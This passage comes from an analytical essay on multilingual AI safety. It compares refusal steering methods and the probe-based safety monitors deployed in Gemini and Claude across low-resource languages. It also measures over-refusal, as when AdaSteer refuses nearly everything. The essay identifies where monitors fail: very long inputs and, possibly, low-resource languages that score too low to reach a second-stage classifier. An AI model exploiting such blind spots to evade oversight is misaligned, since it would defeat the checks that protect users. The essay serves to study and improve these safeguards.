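- Same error rates: the model answers the same share of harmful requests and refuses the same share of harmless ones in every language.
- Best result for the worst-served language: one finds the lowest score that each method gets in any language and prefers the method whose lowest score is highest.

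The same intervention can produce very different results in different languages. Aziz and colleagues applied one direction, strength and threshold to every language in Qwen2.5, without using target-language examples. The model then refused 23.3% of harmful requests and 6.2% of harmless ones in Amharic, compared with 87.6% and 48.4% in Yoruba. Which of the two languages is better served depends on whether one counts harmful requests or harmless ones.

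The other measures also give conflicting results. The table shows the lowest and highest refusal rates in the six low-resource languages for Llama-3.1. Selectivity is again the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Average selectivity | Lowest selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 9.8–44.8% | 0.8–9.8% | 26.6 | 2.8 |
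| Classifier without target-language examples | 8.9–33.4% | 1.0–8.6% | 19.0 | 2.9 |
| Classifier with 32 examples of each kind | 32.3–64.2% | 1.4–9.2% | 41.5 | 23.5 |
| AdaSteer with the same examples | 83.4–93.2% | 79.2–92.2% | 1.3 | −6.2 |

AdaSteer's success rate varies least across languages, but only because it makes the model refuse nearly everything. A model that refused every request would have equal success and error rates in all languages, but it would be useless. The classifier without target-language examples also narrows the gap in refusals of harmful requests, from 35.0 to 24.5 points, but it does so by lowering the refusal rate in every language.

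Judging methods by their worst-served language rules out AdaSteer, but it can miss changes in other languages. Amharic has the lowest selectivity before steering, and its selectivity hardly changes under the classifier without target-language examples. By this measure, that classifier is therefore no worse than no steering, even though selectivity falls in the other five languages.

Improving the worst result can also widen the gap between languages. In Qwen2.5, the target-language examples raised selectivity from 17.1 to 21.8 in Amharic, the worst language, and from 47.0 to 58.7 in Khmer, the best, so the gap grew from 29.9 to 36.9 points. Sinhala speakers who ask only harmless questions were worse off, because the model's refusal rate on those questions rose from 16.8% to 25.6%.

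A sensible minimum standard is that a safeguard should not reduce selectivity below that of the unmodified model in any language. The classifier with target-language examples meets this standard in all 18 combinations of model and language. Without those examples, it fails in five of the six languages in Llama.

An average over languages would hide such failures. Without target-language examples, average selectivity in Qwen2.5 is 38.6, more than twice that for Amharic. Yoruba is close to the average at 39.2, but the model refuses nearly half of harmless Yoruba requests. Judging whether a safeguard is fair therefore requires both error rates for each language, the share of harmful requests answered and the share of harmless requests refused.

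### Probes in deployed products

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both published reports in January 2026 on activation probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, scores hidden states along a learned direction, so it could have the same problems in other languages as a concept direction. Probes are attractive because they use hidden states the model already computes, so they need much less computation than a second language model checking every conversation.

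*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the deployment of such probes in the public versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the probe's score is high enough, a stronger classifier examines the conversation.

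Anthropic tested this system for a month in shadow deployment, scoring real traffic in the background. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that both companies now use systems of this type. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, Anthropic also uses a probe to screen all traffic for cyber misuse in Claude Opus 5. These systems monitor conversations and can trigger a block, but they do not add a direction to change what the model writes. They are therefore evidence that companies use internal monitoring in products, but not that they use steering.

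Neither report breaks down its main results by language. Kramár and colleagues give nine error rates, grouped by input length, number of turns and type of request or attack. Cunningham and colleagues give a single refusal rate, 0.05%, for all production traffic. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic compared English with several low-resource languages for the first time, but the comparison measures how accurately the model answers, not how well the safeguards work.

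An overall refusal rate can hide a large difference between languages. Suppose a language makes up 0.1% of traffic and the system refuses 5% of requests in it, a hundred times the usual rate. The overall rate would rise only from 0.05% to about 0.055%.

Kramár and colleagues' results show this effect for long inputs. One of their probes missed 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of attacks placed in very long inputs, but its overall weighted error was only 3.5%, slightly lower than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used as a classifier. The researchers found the weakness because they tested long inputs separately. Training the same kind of probe on long inputs reduced the missed attacks to 1.3% but required 22 times the resources.

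A change of language could cause a similar failure, though neither report establishes whether it does. The two-stage design would make a downward shift in scores especially harmful. In Anthropic's test, the probe passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier. If harmful requests in Amharic scored too low on the probe, the stronger classifier would never receive them, however well it could classify Amharic text. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, which favours a high threshold and would make such misses more likely. Training the probes on traffic in many languages might prevent the problem, and publishing the error rates for each language would show whether it had.

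### Remedies and their costs

Developers could keep one English direction, calibrate it for each language, pool directions from several languages, translate requests into English first, or train the model on more balanced data. All five options need a test set in each language, with native speakers to check the requests and at least some of the answers. The table shows what else each needs.

| Remedy | Data in the target language | Other work for native speakers | Cost while the model runs |
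|---|---|---|---|
| One English direction | None | None | Almost none |
| Calibration for each language | 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests | Check 64 requests | 0.7–2.2% more time |
| Pooled directions | Word lists or labelled texts, if the language is in the pool | Check translations and ratings | Almost none |
| Translation into English | None, if a good translation system exists | Check translations of both ordinary and harmful requests | A translation and another pass through the model |
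| More balanced training | Large amounts of text and safety examples | Check the text, and write or correct examples | None, but training costs more |

A single English direction often works, which is the best argument for using one. Wang and colleagues found that the English refusal direction transferred well across safety-aligned languages, and Yoo and colleagues found only a small advantage for a language's own persona direction. But using one direction takes so little work that developers can apply it to languages in which they have never tested it, and the fall in Llama's refusals in Khmer shows why this is risky.

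Aziz and colleagues favour calibrating a separate threshold for each language, which gave the best selectivity in 17 of their 18 combinations. The 64 examples per language are enough to set a threshold but not to test it. If the true rate of false refusals is 10%, a sample of 32 harmless requests will contain at most one false refusal about 16% of the time, so the safeguard could look much better than it is. Their test set has 1,072 requests per language. Testing 100 languages this way would take about 107,000 requests, compared with 6,400 for calibration. A system with separate thresholds also has to identify the language of each request, which is difficult when people mix languages.

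Pooling across languages can improve a direction with little extra work. Aziz and colleagues found that removing a direction pooled from ten high-resource languages reduced refusals more than removing the English one in Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2, and about equally in Llama. This suggests that the pooled direction captures more of what controls refusal. Laurent and colleagues pooled word lists instead, arguing that words can be translated more reliably than sentences, which makes new languages easy to add. But their gains in low-resource languages were small, and they did not test any language outside the pool.

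Translating requests into English lets developers use the safeguards they have tested most, but it takes more computation than running a probe on the original request. The probe reuses hidden states that the model has already computed, while a translation gives the model a second text to process. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% to computation, and translating every request would remove much of that advantage. Translation is also least reliable for many of the languages that most need a remedy, and Mahmoud and colleagues' results show how much accuracy can fall with a weaker translation system.

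Ivanova calls for broader training data and for safety methods that do not require a language to be well resourced. Balanced training is the most expensive remedy, but it may be the only one for cases such as Amharic in Qwen2.5, where steering often failed even after the classifier detected the harm. Aziz and colleagues also say that their method does not replace multilingual safety training.

Collecting the data is hard even for a language with many advantages. *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Philippy, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Luxembourgish, which has only about 400,000 speakers but is an official language, is close to German and has an active online press. Yoruba and Sundanese each have 50 to 100 times as many speakers but fewer Wikipedia articles and less text in Common Crawl. Even so, models often confuse Luxembourgish with German,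 and much of the supposed training data is unusable. In a sample of 100,000 English–Luxembourgish sentence pairs from CCMatrix, a large collection of translations from the web, 99.4% of the sentences labelled Luxembourgish were not in that language. In the NLLB collection, the figure was 21.4%.

Better data required knowledge of the language and its sources. One project used articles a Luxembourgish news publisher had written in several languages. Because the versions were on different websites and were often not exact translations, the researchers first matched articles on similar subjects published within three days of each other, then matched sentences.

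Philippy and colleagues conclude that transfer from large languages and work on the smaller language complement each other. In one experiment, models wrote better Luxembourgish when the instructions in their examples were in English, French or German than when everything was in Luxembourgish. Combining a direction from high-resource languages with a threshold from the target language has also worked, which fits this conclusion. That combination is probably the best first step for a developer with few native speakers to consult, as long as they spend most of their time testing.

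### Whether equal control imposes English concepts

Making control equally strong across languages could suppress cultural differences. If researchers define success with English examples, a method can score well by making the model's behaviour in every language more like its behaviour in English. This concern applies to Xu and colleagues' translated examples of duty and to Laurent and colleagues' word lists with English ratings. Laurent and colleagues describe the universality of their method as "mathematical rather than cultural". They also asked for the Javanese prompts in an informal style, so their results provide little evidence about steering in the polite forms of the language.

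Ivanova notes that culture and law also partly determine which requests a model should refuse. Her test set consists of translated English requests, one of which asks for a defamatory article about a US president's heroin addiction. The Bashkir version tests whether the model refuses what worried the writers of an English dataset, rather than what Bashkir speakers would consider dangerous or offensive.

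Some differences between languages are legitimate, and uniform control, such as making all answers match the English ones, could remove them along with errors. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, asked four models the same factual questions in six languages and measured how far their answers differed, with 0 meaning identical distributions of answers. The average difference was 0.41 for people's occupations, where several answers can be correct, and 0.13 for capital cities.

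But control can also move English answers toward those in other languages. Manev steered Gemma 3 12B to answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian, and the answers moved closer in eight of nine tests. Prompting the model to take the perspective of someone from the relevant culture worked about as often and depended less on finding the right settings. All three languages have plenty of text, so the experiment does not show that a model knows enough about a smaller culture for either method to work.

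The main reply to the cultural objection is that a weaker safeguard is not a form of cultural respect. If a model followed Amharic speakers' norms, it would refuse the requests they consider harmful and answer the others. Qwen2.5 instead rarely refused either kind, and did so at about the same rate, which looks more like a failure to distinguish them than like a different standard. Oppong and colleagues' comparison also counts against a cultural explanation, because adapting requests to local culture hardly changed how much of the English harm signal remained.

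IndoSafety is a more direct test because native speakers wrote or edited its harmful requests. Aziz and colleagues' steering greatly increased refusals of these requests in all three models, so a direction from high-resource languages can help enforce a standard that local people set.

The reply is less convincing for harmless requests. The ones in the IndoSafety test originated in English, so the experiment doesn't measure how often steering blocks something that Indonesian speakers find acceptable. The reply is also less convincing for sentiment and politeness, because nobody is left unprotected when a model is hard to steer towards English ideas of cheerfulness.

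Using a direction from the target language does not by itself solve the problem, because that direction reflects what the model learned in training, which may not match its users' values. If Qwen3's assistant persona in Chinese partly consists of following rules, as Yoo and colleagues suggest, steering with the Chinese direction could make the model follow rules more, whether or not Chinese speakers want that.

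Researchers could ask speakers of each language to label requests and rate words without seeing the English labels. If the labels agree, as they probably would for instructions on making a bomb, developers should aim for equally low error rates in every language. If they differ, developers should calibrate with the local labels, and the same request could then correctly get different answers in different languages. For a calibration set of 64 requests, this would add little to the cost of checking the translations. Speakers of the same language may also disagree, so several people, including some from different regions and age groups, should label each item.
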